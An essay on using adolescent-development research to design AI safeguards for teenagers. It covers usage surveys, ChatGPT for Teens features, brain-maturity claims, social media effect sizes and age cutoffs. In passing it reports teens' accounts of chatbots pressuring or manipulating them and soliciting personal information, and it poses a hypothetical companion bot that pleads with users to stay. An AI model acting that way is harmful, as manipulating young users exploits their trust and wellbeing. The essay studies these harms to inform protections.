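# How research on adolescent development should shape AI safeguards for teenagers

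## Teenagers, conversational AI and the safeguards now in use

A conversational system is an AI model that answers in open-ended dialogue. Companies sell some of these systems, such as ChatGPT, as assistants and others, such as Character.AI and Replika, as companions that can play a friend or a fictional character. Teenagers use both kinds, mostly for information, schoolwork and fun, and sometimes for advice or comfort. Companies originally built the most popular systems for adults. A safeguard is any rule, training choice, filter, interface feature or account setting meant to reduce harm to the user.

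Some companies have added safeguards for users under 18, and OpenAI says that developmental science informs its own. Developmental science studies how thinking, self-control and relationships change as people grow up. Most of this research predates ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022, so designers who want to use it have to work out how far findings about teenagers' interactions with friends, parents or teachers apply to their interactions with chatbots.

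### Who counts as an adolescent

Adolescence begins at puberty and ends when a person takes on adult roles, and neither happens at a fixed age. The American Psychological Association's 2025 health advisory on AI defines it as ages 10 to 25, according to UNC School of Education's *Espelage joins APA advisory panel on report calling for guardrails*. The advisory panel also warned that age is not a foolproof marker of maturity. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026) uses 13 to 18 because most platforms allow independent use from 13 and special legal protections last until 18. Most products likewise treat users aged 13 to 17 as teenagers.

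Because of this mismatch, a psychologist's sample of "adolescents" may include 11-year-olds, whom the product's terms exclude, and 22-year-olds, who get the adult version. Here, "teenager" means someone aged 13 to 17 unless a study covers other ages.

### How many teenagers use these systems, and for what

*Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025) reports that 64% of US teenagers say they "ever use" an AI chatbot "like ChatGPT, Copilot or Character.ai". The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan US polling organisation, surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in September and October 2025. It reached them through their parents, who belong to a panel that the polling firm Ipsos recruits mainly by random sampling of home addresses. The margin of error is 3.3 percentage points. The 64% includes the 18% of teenagers who use a chatbot less often than several times a week,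 while about 28% use one daily. Some 59% of teenagers use ChatGPT and 9% use Character.AI.

Pew's *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) found that 57% of teenagers had used a chatbot to search for information, 54% for help with schoolwork and 47% for fun. Only 16% had used one for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Parents somewhat underestimate how many teenagers use chatbots, as only about half think their own teenager does.

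A newer survey, *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), includes younger children. The polling firm SSRS conducted it for Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates technology for families and campaigns on the subject, and questioned 1,204 US children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. The questionnaire began by defining AI broadly enough to include the summaries at the top of a Google search, and 86% of the children had used AI in that sense. A smaller share, 67%, had used chatbots, rising from 58% at ages 9 to 12 to 77% at 16 and 17.

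The two surveys give very different figures for emotional use. Among the children who use AI, 37% told Common Sense Media that they had used it for "discussing your feelings or personal problems". That is roughly 32% of all children in the sample, compared with 12% in Pew's survey. Growth over the half year between the surveys may explain some of the gap, but the wording probably explains a good deal of it. A boy who complains to ChatGPT about his maths teacher has discussed a personal problem, but he may not think he got emotional support. The 37% also includes every answer other than "never", and 14 of those percentage points come from children who do this less than once a month. When Common Sense Media asked all the children whom they would turn to first about their feelings, 56% chose a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot.

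British figures for overall use are similar. Neugnot-Cerioli cites a UK survey in which 64% of 9- to 17-year-olds had used chatbots. In *Use and perceptions of Artificial Intelligence among adolescents in Bradford, England*, Yap, Orben and colleagues (2026) found that 73.5% of 1,443 pupils aged 12 to 15 used generative AI at least once or twice a year, and 25.5% used it daily.

All of these numbers depend on what young people remember and are willing to admit. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth* (Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues, 2026) instead used data from the phones or tablets of 6,488 participants aged 4 to 17, covering September 2024 to April 2025. The devices ran Aura, a monitoring app that parents buy. Among 15- to 17-year-olds, 50.4% had used a generative AI app, as had 42.0% of those aged 13 and 14 and 20.5% of those aged 10 to 12, who are below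 the usual minimum age.

The median user spent 0.18 minutes a day in these apps, about eleven seconds, while the heaviest averaged almost three hours. Both figures are probably underestimates because the method missed voice input and anything typed in a web browser. The families sampled were also unusual in having paid for monitoring software, and five of the eight authors worked for the company that sells it. Still, these limitations don't easily explain such a large skew, which suggests that a safeguard against heavy use concerns a small group whose use doesn't show in an average.

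In *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots*, the same group of researchers (Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues, 2026) studied what young people typed. They used a language model, with human review, to sort the messages of 3,363 Aura users by theme, grouping together everything one person typed into one app on one day. On 62% of these days, the young person used the app as a tool, for instance to solve a problem or edit a text. Sexual role-play appeared on 15%, violence on 15% and friend-like conversation on 6%. The sexual and violent themes were relatively more common among younger users. Because these are shares of days rather than of young people, a few heavy users account for a large part of the totals. Half of the users appear on four days or fewer, while one appears on 247.

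In spring 2025 Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 US teenagers and found that 72% had used an "AI companion". Journalists often quote this figure, but it measures something different from Pew's much lower figures for casual conversation or emotional support. The survey defined AI companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want", a definition that Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) reproduces. The examples in Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) include chatting about one's day, role-playing with characters from a favourite show, and using ChatGPT or Claude as a companion. A teenager who spends every evening with a character on a companion app therefore counts as a user, and one who once told ChatGPT about a bad day could too.

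News reports then turned "have used an AI companion" into "use AI for companionship", which is a stronger claim. Michael Robb, who co-wrote the survey, has wondered whether some respondents confused companions with general chatbots, although he told Education Week (2025) that the true number is likely still large. The 72% is a poor estimate of how many teenagers have anything like a relationship with a machine, given Pew's figures of 16% for casual conversation and 9% for Character.AI. Pew's figures do not refute the 72%, however, because the two surveys asked different questions.

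### Where a safeguard can sit

Suppose a 15-year-old asks a chatbot for a plan to live on 600 calories a day. The company can intervene at several points.

The deepest safeguard is the model's own behaviour. The company writes down how the model should respond and trains it until its answers mostly fit. OpenAI's version of this document, the Model Spec, has a part that covers users under 18. Training can carry over to phrasings that nobody foresaw, but it doesn't guarantee that any single answer will fit. A lighter safeguard is a prompt, a block of instructions that the company adds to the conversation out of the user's sight, for example that this user is a minor and that the model should not give restrictive diets. The company can rewrite a prompt in an afternoon without retraining the model, though the model may still fail to follow it.

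Classifiers are programs that run alongside the model, scan the user's or the model's messages, and score them for signs of a problem such as disordered eating. When a score passes a set threshold, the company can block the answer, replace it or send the exchange to a human reviewer. Any threshold involves a trade-off, because lowering it catches more teenagers in trouble but also flags more harmless messages, such as those from a pupil writing an essay on famine.

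The remaining safeguards are interface features and account settings. Interface features include break reminders, warnings before an upload and labels that identify the system as AI. They help only if the teenager pays attention to them. Account settings control what is on by default, when the system is available and whether a parent receives parental alerts, which are messages sent when the system detects signs of serious risk. Settings for parents work only if a parent has linked an account.

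A reviewer should ask which safeguards a developmental finding supports. Evidence that late-night use reduces teenagers' sleep would support a setting that closes the app at night, but it would have little bearing on how the model should talk about diets.

### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, which rated the product an unacceptable risk in October 2026, describes it as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features. It is not a separate app or model. OpenAI turns it on for users who give their age as 13 to 17 or whom its age-prediction system takes to be under 18.

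OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) lists four commitments behind the design: to put teenagers' safety first, to encourage support from people in the real world, to treat teenagers like teenagers, and to be open about how the system should behave. Ann O'Leary, a vice president at the company, said the third means neither talking down to teenagers nor exposing them to unsuitable material (Ortutay, 2026, *Meet OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn’t talk about sex or suicide*). These commitments can conflict. A message to a mother about her 17-year-old's eating serves safety and real-world support, but the 17-year-old may well feel that it treats her like a child. Putting safety first implies that it outranks the other commitments, but OpenAI does not say in the announcement how much privacy or freedom teenagers may have to give up for it.

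Much of ChatGPT for Teens concerns schoolwork. Study Mode gives guiding questions, hints and checks of understanding instead of a finished answer. If a teenager seems to be taking a shortcut through an assignment, a reminder points them to Study Mode. With Study Hours, the teenager or a linked parent can set times when new chats start in that mode. The product also offers quizzes and interactive visualisations. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* reports that the visualisations cover more than 300 topics, from integrals to mitosis.

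A second set of features limits content. The "Reduce sensitive content" setting is on by default, and the teenager cannot switch it off. OpenAI lists self-harm, violence, eating disorders, dangerous activities and explicit sexual or graphic material as the higher-risk areas for its under-18 protections. A reminder before some image uploads also warns against sharing private pictures.

Other features concern how teenagers relate to the system. ChatGPT reminds teenagers to take breaks more often than it reminds adults, and its interface includes cues that identify it as AI. The under-18 rules bar romantic language and any suggestion that the model has feelings. Teenagers can still choose an accent colour and a voice.

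Parents get controls only if both they and the teenager agree to link accounts. They can then set Quiet Hours, during which ChatGPT is unavailable, manage some other settings and receive alerts about possible self-harm. OpenAI added alerts for violent threats in July 2026 and for eating disorders with the August launch. The Next Web reports that Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, said employees review all flagged content before a parent is alerted and the company aims to notify parents within an hour. O'Leary told Ortutay that the teen version should be safe even without parental controls. If so, most of the protection has to come from the defaults and the model's behaviour.

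Meta similarly puts minors on Instagram into teen accounts with stricter limits on content, chat and privacy. In July 2026 it said that it would also alert parents when their teenagers talk to its AI about self-harm. Jim Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, argues that companion apps are not safe for children at all, because their makers design them to create attachment. Jonas defends a teen version of ChatGPT by arguing that teenagers will use AI anyway and that the alternative is less safe. Her argument is reasonable for a general assistant that most teenagers already have, but weaker for companion apps, which far fewer of them use.

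### What each kind of study can show

Jonas also said that OpenAI had run randomised trials of Study Mode and was seeing gains in performance, but she declined to give figures. Published trial results would be a different kind of evidence from the surveys above.

A cross-sectional study, which measures people once, can show how common something is and what is associated with it. In the 2026 census, 54% of children who use AI daily said they felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of those who use it less than once a month or never. Heavy use may make children lonely, lonely children may turn to AI, or something else, such as a move to a new school, may cause both. Common Sense Media says that a single survey cannot determine which explanation is right, and a bigger one would not help.

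A longitudinal study follows the same people over time, so researchers can see whether loneliness rises after heavy use begins or was there before. Anne Maheux, who led the two device studies, has called for such studies, according to Contemporary Pediatrics' *Anne Maheux, PhD, discusses trends in youth adoption of generative AI* (2026). The Bradford pupils belong to a longitudinal project, but the figures on their AI use come from a single round, so they are cross-sectional for now. Even a long series of measurements does not rule out outside causes. For example, a parents' divorce could lead a teenager to start using a chatbot and, some months later, to become lonely.

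In a randomised trial, researchers might switch break reminders on for a randomly chosen half of a group of teenagers and off for the other half, then compare how they sleep. With enough participants, the two halves should be alike in everything else, so a clear difference between them is very likely due to the reminders. Trials usually cover a narrow question and a short period, and researchers cannot ethically assign teenagers to a treatment they expect to harm them. The main result of a trial is also an average. If most users spend seconds a day with a chatbot and a few spend hours, a reminder could do those few a great deal of good, or some harm, while barely changing the average.

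## Testing whether a developmental finding can justify a safeguard

Teenagers differ from adults in many ways, and most of those differences don't tell anyone how to build a chatbot. Arat (2026), in *Social Machines, Sensitive Minds*, a Princeton thesis, complains that policy debates call teenagers vulnerable without specifying which traits make them so, or how those traits interact with a chatbot's design. When someone cites a developmental finding in support of a safeguard, a reviewer can ask four questions about it:

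- Have researchers found the same thing repeatedly among adolescents, and in more than one country?
- Do adolescents differ from adults in this respect, or does the safeguard belong to everyone?
- Does the finding carry over from a laboratory task or a group of friends to a conversation with a machine?
- Has anyone changed the design and seen a change in an outcome that matters?

Replication matters because many well-known results in psychology come from small groups in one country. Neugnot-Cerioli warns that Western assumptions about adolescence, autonomy and technology may not hold elsewhere.

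A study has to include both teenagers and adults to show who should get a safeguard. If 40-year-olds believe a chatbot's invented references as readily as 14-year-olds do, every version of the product should warn users about them.

Whether a finding transfers to chatbots is often the hardest thing to judge. Psychologists know a good deal about how teenagers behave when their friends are watching, but a chatbot has no standing at school and cannot drop anyone from a group. An effect that depends on status among friends may therefore shrink or vanish when a teenager is talking to a chatbot.

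Even a finding that passes these three tests may not support a particular safeguard, because the safeguard may not work. The best evidence of whether it works comes from experiments that change the design. Neugnot-Cerioli summarises a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students practised maths with a GPT-4 tutor. Students with an ordinary ChatGPT-style interface did better during practice but worse once they lost access to it. A version with hints and guardrails reduced this harm. Bastani and colleagues measured what students could do without the tool, which matters more than how much they used or liked it. Whether adults would have shown the same pattern is a separate question, and the hints might help them too.

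### The claim that the brain matures at 25

The popular claim that the brain is not mature until 25 is a good test case, because people have already used it to argue about driving laws and criminal sentences.

The age of 25 goes back to Jay Giedd, a psychiatrist at the US National Institute of Mental Health, whose team scanned the same children and teenagers every two years. In the Time magazine article *What Makes Teens Tick*, Wallis and Dell (2004) quote him as saying that the team had first planned to follow children until about 18 or 20, and that if it had to pick a number now, "we'd probably go to age 25". That remark could be about how long to keep scanning, but later in the article Giedd gives 25 as the best estimate of when the brain is truly mature, so journalists did not simply make the claim up.

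The data on when brain development ends were thin. *Crime, Culpability and the Adolescent Brain* (Beckman, 2004) describes a study, in the news that year, that followed 13 people between the ages of 4 and 21. Their brains were still changing at 21, the oldest age in the study, so it could show that development continues that long but not when it ends. Some researchers at the time put the end of brain growth at 20.

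By the following February, the claim that the brain matures at 25 had reached state legislatures. Williamson's *Teens' Risk-taking All in Their Heads?* (2005), in the Washington Post, reported that the brain region that restrains risky behaviour is not fully formed until 25. A Virginia senator cited brain research in support of a bill to stop drivers under 18 from using mobile phones, and the state Senate passed it within weeks. Giedd's project by then covered ages 4 to 26, so it could provide very little evidence about change after 26. BBC Science Focus' *'Your brain isn't fully formed until you're 25'* compares inferring an endpoint from such data to watching the Olympic 100-metre final and concluding that sprinters can't run any further.

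The broad pattern of brain development replicates. *Structural brain development between childhood and adulthood* (Mills, Goddings and colleagues, 2016) found that its course was consistent across four longitudinal samples from the United States, the Netherlands and Norway. This consistency is reassuring, although all three countries are rich and Western. An end point at 25 doesn't replicate, because the age at which development appears to end depends on what researchers measure.

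Mousley, Bethlehem and colleagues (2025), in *Topological turning points across the human lifespan*, compared scans of 3,802 people from birth to 90 and worked out how efficiently each brain's regions connect. One measure of how the network is organised peaked at about 20 and another at 29, while some rose until 90. When the researchers combined the measures, the overall direction of change shifted at around 9, 32, 66 and 83, but not at 25. They compared different people at each age, so their curves may partly reflect differences between generations. Psychology Today's *New Study Shows 'Teen' Brain Development Continues to Age 32* repeated the old claim about age 25 with 32 in its place.

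Bethlehem and Seidlitz, researchers who work on brain growth charts, told IFLScience that the mid-twenties figure has some basis, since many brain regions have reached their maximum volume by then. They added that this does not mean the brain stops changing afterwards or cannot function at a developed level earlier.

The claim is hard for a designer to use because it groups 14-year-olds with 24-year-olds. Anyone who took it as a reason for ChatGPT for Teens would also have to enrol most university students. The claim is also of little use for judging any one person's maturity. Giedd himself told CBS News, in *Teens' Brains Key To Their Impulsiveness*, that scientists could not scan an individual's brain and draw conclusions about that person's maturity. More recent attempts have had mixed results. Whitmore, Weston and Mills (2023), in *BrainAGE as a measure of maturation during early adolescence*,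 estimated how old children's brains looked relative to their real age. Children with older-looking brains tended to be further into puberty, but the relationship between brain age and thinking skills differed between the two statistical models the researchers tried.

Dutch criminal law shows that the brain research cited for a policy may give it little support. Dutch courts can sentence some people in their early twenties as juveniles. *Real Neurolaw in the Netherlands*, an analysis of the science cited for this change, traces part of the justification to three neuroscience papers. One of them compared 8 children, 11 adolescents and 11 young adults aged 18 to 22. The young adults showed more activity than the adolescents in parts of the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead involved in planning and self-control. Even if such a small study were right, it would suggest that young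 adults differ from the juveniles the law groups them with.

### Reading behaviour off a brain scan

Anyone who bases a chatbot rule on brain scans has to infer how teenagers think or behave from what their brains look like. One common method is reverse inference, in which a researcher sees activity in a brain region and concludes that the person was in a particular mental state. For example, a researcher might infer fear from activity in the amygdala, a structure that responds to emotion. In 2006 the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack explained why this kind of inference is often weak. Most regions take part in many mental processes, so the strength of the inference depends on how rarely the region is active in other mental states.

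Suppose the amygdala is active in 80% of scans when people are afraid and in 40% when they are not. If 50 of the 100 people in an experiment are afraid, the amygdala will be active in 40 of them and in 20 of the others. Seeing the activity therefore raises the probability that a person is afraid from 50% to 40/60, or about 67%. This is some evidence of fear, but much less than a picture of a highlighted amygdala suggests.

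Research on how teenagers read faces ran into this difficulty. In a 1999 experiment that Beckman describes, Abigail Baird, Deborah Yurgelun-Todd and others showed people photographs of frightened faces. The amygdala responded in both teenagers and adults, but the prefrontal cortex responded much less in teenagers, who also often mistook fear for anger. This seemed to show that teenagers have little restraint on their emotions. When Baird later used the faces of people the teenagers knew, their prefrontal cortex became active and they named the right emotion more than 95% of the time. Her explanation was that teenagers pay attention to what matters to them, and the original photographs looked very dated.

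In Beatriz Luna's experiments at the University of Pittsburgh, volunteers had to avoid looking at a light when it appeared. Adolescents' prefrontal cortex was considerably more active than adults' during this task, and from age 14 they did as well as adults. So researchers have interpreted both less and more prefrontal activity as signs of an immature brain. Either interpretation may be right for its own task, but a designer can't infer teenagers' behaviour from brain activity alone and has to measure it.

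The claim about 25 requires an even larger inference, because it mostly concerns the brain's structure. Williamson reports that both Giedd and critics of brain imaging stressed that nobody had proved a correlation between the brain changes and behaviour. The evidence has grown since, but *Neurodevelopmental justice*, a recent article on criminal responsibility in Puerto Rico, still cautions that differences in neural maturation do not correspond directly to differences in behaviour.

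No one has used the claim to change a chatbot and measured the result, and it is hard to see what they would change. In the earlier example, a 15-year-old asks for a 600-calorie diet plan. A designer who knows that her prefrontal cortex will go on developing for ten years might conclude that she can't weigh the risks and that the chatbot should refuse. Another might conclude that she needs practice in making decisions and that the chatbot should explain the risks and let her think. Giedd told Wallis and Dell that making mistakes is part of how the brain best grows, which would seem to favour the second designer, but the fact that her brain is still developing is consistent with both rules and so can't help anyone choose between them.

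Studies of behaviour can be more useful. *Adolescent Brain Development and Progressive Legal Responsibility in the Latin American Context* describes research on 5,404 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries, in which reasoning reached adult level at about 16 and self-control matured later. This evidence is stronger on replication and comparison with adults, and it suggests conditions under which teenagers may need more help. We don't yet know whether the finding holds in conversations with a chatbot.

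### What research on social media found

Research on teenagers and social media, which is older than research on teenagers and chatbots, shows that a small average effect can mislead in either direction.

In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed three large surveys from the United States and the United Kingdom, with 355,358 participants. Researchers can measure wellbeing and technology use in many defensible ways, and may unintentionally pick the one that gives a striking answer. Orben and Przybylski therefore ran the analysis in thousands of ways and looked at the whole range of results. Teenagers who used more technology had slightly lower wellbeing, but technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation, and regularly eating potatoes had almost as negative an association with wellbeing.

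A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and squaring it gives the share of variance explained. A correlation of 0.10 or −0.10 therefore explains 1% of the variance, and Orben and Przybylski's 0.4% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. The 1% measures how much better one could predict teenagers' wellbeing from their use than by guessing the average for everyone, not the share of teenagers affected. If use and wellbeing both follow a bell curve and their correlation is −0.10, about 53% of the heavier-using half will have below-average wellbeing, compared with 47% of the lighter-using half.

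Now suppose that wellbeing scores have a standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread, of 10 points. A correlation of −0.10 means that teenagers who are one standard deviation higher in use score 1 point lower on average. If use really does cause the difference, and susceptible teenagers use social media no more than others, at least three quite different populations could produce that figure:

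| Who is affected | Effect of one standard deviation more use | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1 point lower | 1 point lower |
| One in ten | 10 points lower; no effect on the rest | 1 point lower |
| Three in ten | 10 points lower for two of them, 10 points higher for the third; no effect on the rest | 1 point lower |

A drop of 10 points would take a teenager from the middle of the group to roughly the bottom sixth. A company could reasonably leave the product alone if every teenager loses 1 point, but if one in ten loses 10 points, it should try to find and protect those teenagers. A single survey cannot distinguish between these two cases, and the possibility of a badly affected minority is not evidence that one exists.

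To find out whether social media affects teenagers differently, researchers have to measure the same people many times. In *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent* (2020), Ine Beyens and colleagues surveyed 63 Dutch 14- and 15-year-olds six times a day for a week. When they had been browsing social media, 46% tended to feel better, 44% felt no different and 10% felt worse. Each teenager gave only about 34 answers, so some of this variation is probably noise. Feeling worse for an hour is also not lasting harm. But if the pattern is real, limiting browsing for everyone would make more of these teenagers feel worse than it would make feel better.

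The effects of social media may also depend on age. *Windows of developmental sensitivity to social media* (Orben et al., 2022) reported on 17,409 young people in the UK aged 10 to 21. Heavier use than usual predicted lower life satisfaction a year later at ages 11 to 13 for girls, 14 to 15 for boys, and 19 for both. A fall in life satisfaction also predicted heavier use later, at all ages. A safeguard for users aged 13 to 17 would miss girls aged 11 and 12 and everyone aged 19. However, the study relied on people's own estimates of their use, and the age findings need to be replicated elsewhere before anyone builds them into a product.

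That last result has a parallel in research on AI. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) describes a longitudinal study of Chinese adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, while dependence did not predict worse mental health. Most of the other studies in the review are cross-sectional. The social media figures shouldn't be applied to chatbots, since a feed mostly shows what other people have posted and a chatbot replies to the teenager, but the need to look for differences between teenagers as well as at the average still applies.

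### Deciding when the evidence is thin

Few findings will pass all four tests in the next year or two, and companies have to choose some design in the meantime. One workable rule is to add a safeguard when the harm it can be expected to prevent outweighs what it takes away from other users, and to ask for stronger evidence the harder the safeguard is to undo. In symbols, the first half of the rule is:

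*p × N × w > C*

Here *p* is the probability that the current design causes the harm, *N* is the number of serious harms the safeguard would prevent each year if it does, *w* is how much one such harm counts compared with one user's loss of the feature, and *C* is the number of users who would feel that loss each year.

A hypothetical companion app has a million teenage users, and its character pleads with them to stay whenever they say goodbye. The designers think there is a 20% chance that this keeps some users up at night often enough to damage their schoolwork and health. If it does, removing the message would prevent 500 such cases a year. About 30,000 users would miss the message. If one serious case counts as much as 1,000 users losing a message they liked, the expected benefit of removing it is 0.2 × 500 × 1,000 = 100,000, compared with a loss of 30,000. The company should therefore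 remove the message, and should do so as long as it thinks the chance of harm is above 6%, the point at which the benefit equals the loss.

Whether a safeguard can be reversed can change whether it should be adopted before the evidence is in. Suppose a trial with a small group of users would settle the question in a year. If the company removes the message now and can restore it should the trial find no harm, the expected net benefit over ten years is 916,000. If it waits for the trial and removes the message only after a bad result, the figure is 846,000. If a legislature bans such messages now and nobody can change the law for ten years, the figure falls to 700,000, because users go without the message for the whole decade even if it turns out to be harmless. With a 20% chance of harm, then, the company should act at once and the legislature should wait for the trial. The law beats waiting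 only if the chance of harm is above about 39%.

All of these inputs are guesses, and *w* is also a moral judgement. If the harm is a death, *w* becomes so large that almost any safeguard seems to pass. But a safeguard might also cause serious harm, for example by leading a teenager to move to an app with no protections or to stop telling anyone about suicidal thoughts. The calculation has to include those harms too, because severity alone can't decide the matter when there are grave risks on both sides.

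### Acting early or waiting

The American Psychological Association's expert panel favours acting early. One member, a psychologist who studies how technology affects children, argues in Scientific American's *How Are AI Chatbots Affecting Teen Development?* that companies usually race to build products for adults and try to add protections for teenagers years later. With AI, she says, they still have a chance to design for young people from the start. She accepts that researchers have a lot to learn but doesn't see that as a reason to wait.

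Neugnot-Cerioli makes a similar case from the iRAISE Lab, a workshop that brought AI companies together with specialists in child development. Models change so fast that findings can go out of date within months, so waiting for long-term studies would leave teenagers unprotected while use grows. The participants set hard limits where the "downside is high and benefits are weak or substitutable". For example, they ruled out romantic role-play with under-18s and language that discourages a teenager from leaving. They left how warm a chatbot's replies should be for further research, because warmth might encourage a teenager to seek help or might make them more dependent. Neugnot-Cerioli says that this is expert judgement and does not prove long-term effects.

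Those who would wait for more research point to what happens when policy is based on too little of it. When lawyers brought brain scans into the debate over the death penalty for juveniles, Giedd told Beckman that the data "just aren't there" for him to testify confidently about teenagers' culpability. Paul Thompson, a co-author of the study of 13 people, thought using science to support essentially moral positions was damaging. In a 2024 review for Nature of Jonathan Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation*, the psychologist Candice Odgers wrote that the evidence does not support the claim that social media caused an epidemic of mental illness. She worried that blaming social media would distract people from the real causes.

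For safeguards that are easy to adopt and withdraw, such as removing the goodbye message, the case for acting early is stronger than the case for waiting. Leaving the message in place is also a decision made without evidence, and teenagers bear the risk. Waiting is easier to justify for bans and laws that would take away something many teenagers value. Neugnot-Cerioli gives the speed at which models change as a reason to act, but it is also a reason not to make rules permanent, since the model they were written for may soon be gone.

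A company can often test a safeguard while introducing it by running a randomised trial. Outsiders then need to see the figures, which OpenAI has not given for its trials of Study Mode. *Youth Wellbeing in the Age of AI*, a commentary on safety testing, calls for long-term measures of wellbeing and independent access to interaction data, with users' privacy protected.

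## Deciding who receives the protections

A 13-year-old and a 17-year-old get the same version of ChatGPT, while an 18-year-old gets a different one. The cutoff of 18 comes from the law, but developmental research gives it some support, because one important group of mental skills stops improving around that age. Still, people of the same age differ so much that any age limit will be wrong for many of them.

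### How well age predicts maturity

Executive function is the set of skills people use to keep a goal in mind, resist an impulse and plan ahead. Tervo-Clemmens, Calabro and colleagues (2023), in *A canonical trajectory of executive function maturation from adolescence to adulthood*, combined four US datasets to see when these skills reach adult level. The data covered 10,766 people aged 8 to 35 and 17 different tasks, including Luna's test with the light. Many earlier studies had assumed that improvement follows a straight line or a simple curve, but this one estimated the shape from the data.

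Of the 23 measures of speed and accuracy, 20 changed reliably with age, and most followed a similar course. Performance improved quickly from age 10 to 15 and more slowly from 15 to 18, then levelled off between 18 and 20. On average, more than 95% of the improvement in accuracy and nearly all of the improvement in speed came before 18.

This evidence supports a line at 18 far better than the claim about the brain at 25 could support a line at any age. But the tasks were emotionally neutral, and self-control under emotion or social pressure may mature later. The participants also all lived in the United States, and their families were richer than average.

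The curve shows an average, and individuals vary widely around it. Between 10 and 15, accuracy rose by about 0.14 standard deviations a year, so 15-year-olds would be about 0.28 standard deviations ahead of 13-year-olds. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen 13-year-old would outscore a randomly chosen 15-year-old about 42% of the time. Part of that overlap is measurement error, because short tasks measure ability imprecisely. But even if measurement error made up half the variance in scores, the 13-year-old would have the higher underlying ability about 39% of the time.

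In *Chronological age and biological maturity are separately positively associated with inhibitory control*, Gilbert, Williams and colleagues (2025) found a similar spread among 736 English pupils aged 9 to 15, who took one test of resisting distraction and another of holding letters in memory. Depending on the test, age explained 6% to 16% of the variation in boys' scores and 21% to 28% in girls'. Age would probably explain less among 13- to 17-year-olds, who are closer together in age and include many whose improvement has already slowed.

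It is unclear whether puberty is a better guide than age. Puberty starts at about 11 in girls and 12 in boys, but anywhere from 8 to 13 in girls and 9 to 14 in boys is common, so classmates can be several years apart. Gilbert and colleagues estimated how far each pupil was from their growth spurt, and this predicted boys' scores slightly better than age did, while age was usually slightly better for girls. The comparison is hard to interpret because the formula for estimating the growth spurt uses age as well as height. *The Effect of Pubertal Status on Self‐Regulation of Behavior and Executive Functions* (França, Segura and colleagues, 2025) found 125 studies of the question, but only 28 had separated the effect of puberty from that of age, and their results were mixed.

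The timing of puberty has a clearer connection with mood. *The role of brain structure in the association between pubertal timing and depression risk*, a study of about 5,300 young people in the United States, found that those who started puberty early had more depressive symptoms later. The effect was small, and larger in girls. A company could hardly use this finding to target safeguards, because it would have to ask 12- and 13-year-olds about their bodies, which is more intrusive than most of the safeguards themselves. But the finding suggests that some of the teenagers who seem most grown-up need at least as much protection as their classmates.

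### Whether younger teenagers fare worse

Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin, who study online harm to young people, surveyed 3,466 Americans aged 13 to 17 about their experiences with chatbots. Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily* summarises the results, which appeared in the Journal of Adolescence in 2026. When asked about 13 kinds of bad experience, 32.3% said a chatbot had made them uncomfortable by asking for personal information, 23.1% had felt manipulated or pressured, and 13.0% reported messages about suicide. The 13-year-olds reported many of these experiences more often than older teenagers, although they were about as likely to have used a chatbot.

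The most quoted figure is that 47.1% had at least one of the 13 experiences, but published accounts differ on whether this is a share of users or of the teenagers surveyed. The university describes it both ways. The study's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Why Young Teens Are Vulnerable to Conversational AI*, doesn't specify. Gallagher (2026), in *Setting Boundaries for AI Companions*, takes it as a share of users.

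About 60.2% of the teenagers in the sample had used a chatbot. It is unclear whether 47.1% of those users had a bad experience, which would be 28% of all the teenagers, or 47.1% of all the teenagers did, which would be 78% of the users. The lower estimate is more likely because only users could have had these experiences, so anyone who quotes the figure as "nearly half of US teenagers" is probably overstating it.

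These self-reports show what teenagers found troubling, but not what the chatbot wrote or whether it did lasting damage. A girl whose homework app asked her age and another whose companion character asked for a photograph might both report an uncomfortable request. Some young people also give outlandish answers for fun, which distorts estimates of rare experiences the most. If 3% of respondents ticked every box as a joke, they would make up nearly a quarter of the 13.0% who reported messages about suicide.

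The survey's figures may be too high. Among users, 49.2% said they had turned to a chatbot for emotional or mental health support. That is about 30% of all the teenagers surveyed, compared with 12% in Pew's survey. Boys were more likely than girls to report every motive for using chatbots and many of the harms, which could be because they use riskier apps or because they select more answers on surveys. Hinduja and Patchin themselves found it counterintuitive that heterosexual teenagers reported more harm than others, since earlier research on online risk had found the reverse.

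The same doubts apply to the result for 13-year-olds. The comparison between ages used simple tests of group percentages, which don't adjust for which apps each group used or for how long. Still, the result is consistent with the keystroke data from Maheux and colleagues, in which sexual and violent themes were relatively more common among younger users. That study did not rely on anyone's memory, but it did not measure harm.

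Older teenagers are more exposed to some other risks. AJMC (2026) reports a 2025 survey in which 19.2% of US adolescents and young adults had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and older teenagers were more likely to have done so than younger ones. A company that protected only 13-year-olds would miss many of the conversations in which bad advice could be most dangerous.

### One rule, age bands or signs of vulnerability

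A single set of rules for everyone under 18 is the easiest to explain to parents, and the company only has to tell minors from adults. But the same rules have to suit both a 13-year-old who has just got her first phone and a 17-year-old who drives to work. Rules strict enough for the 13-year-old will seem childish to the 17-year-old, who may then look for a way around them.

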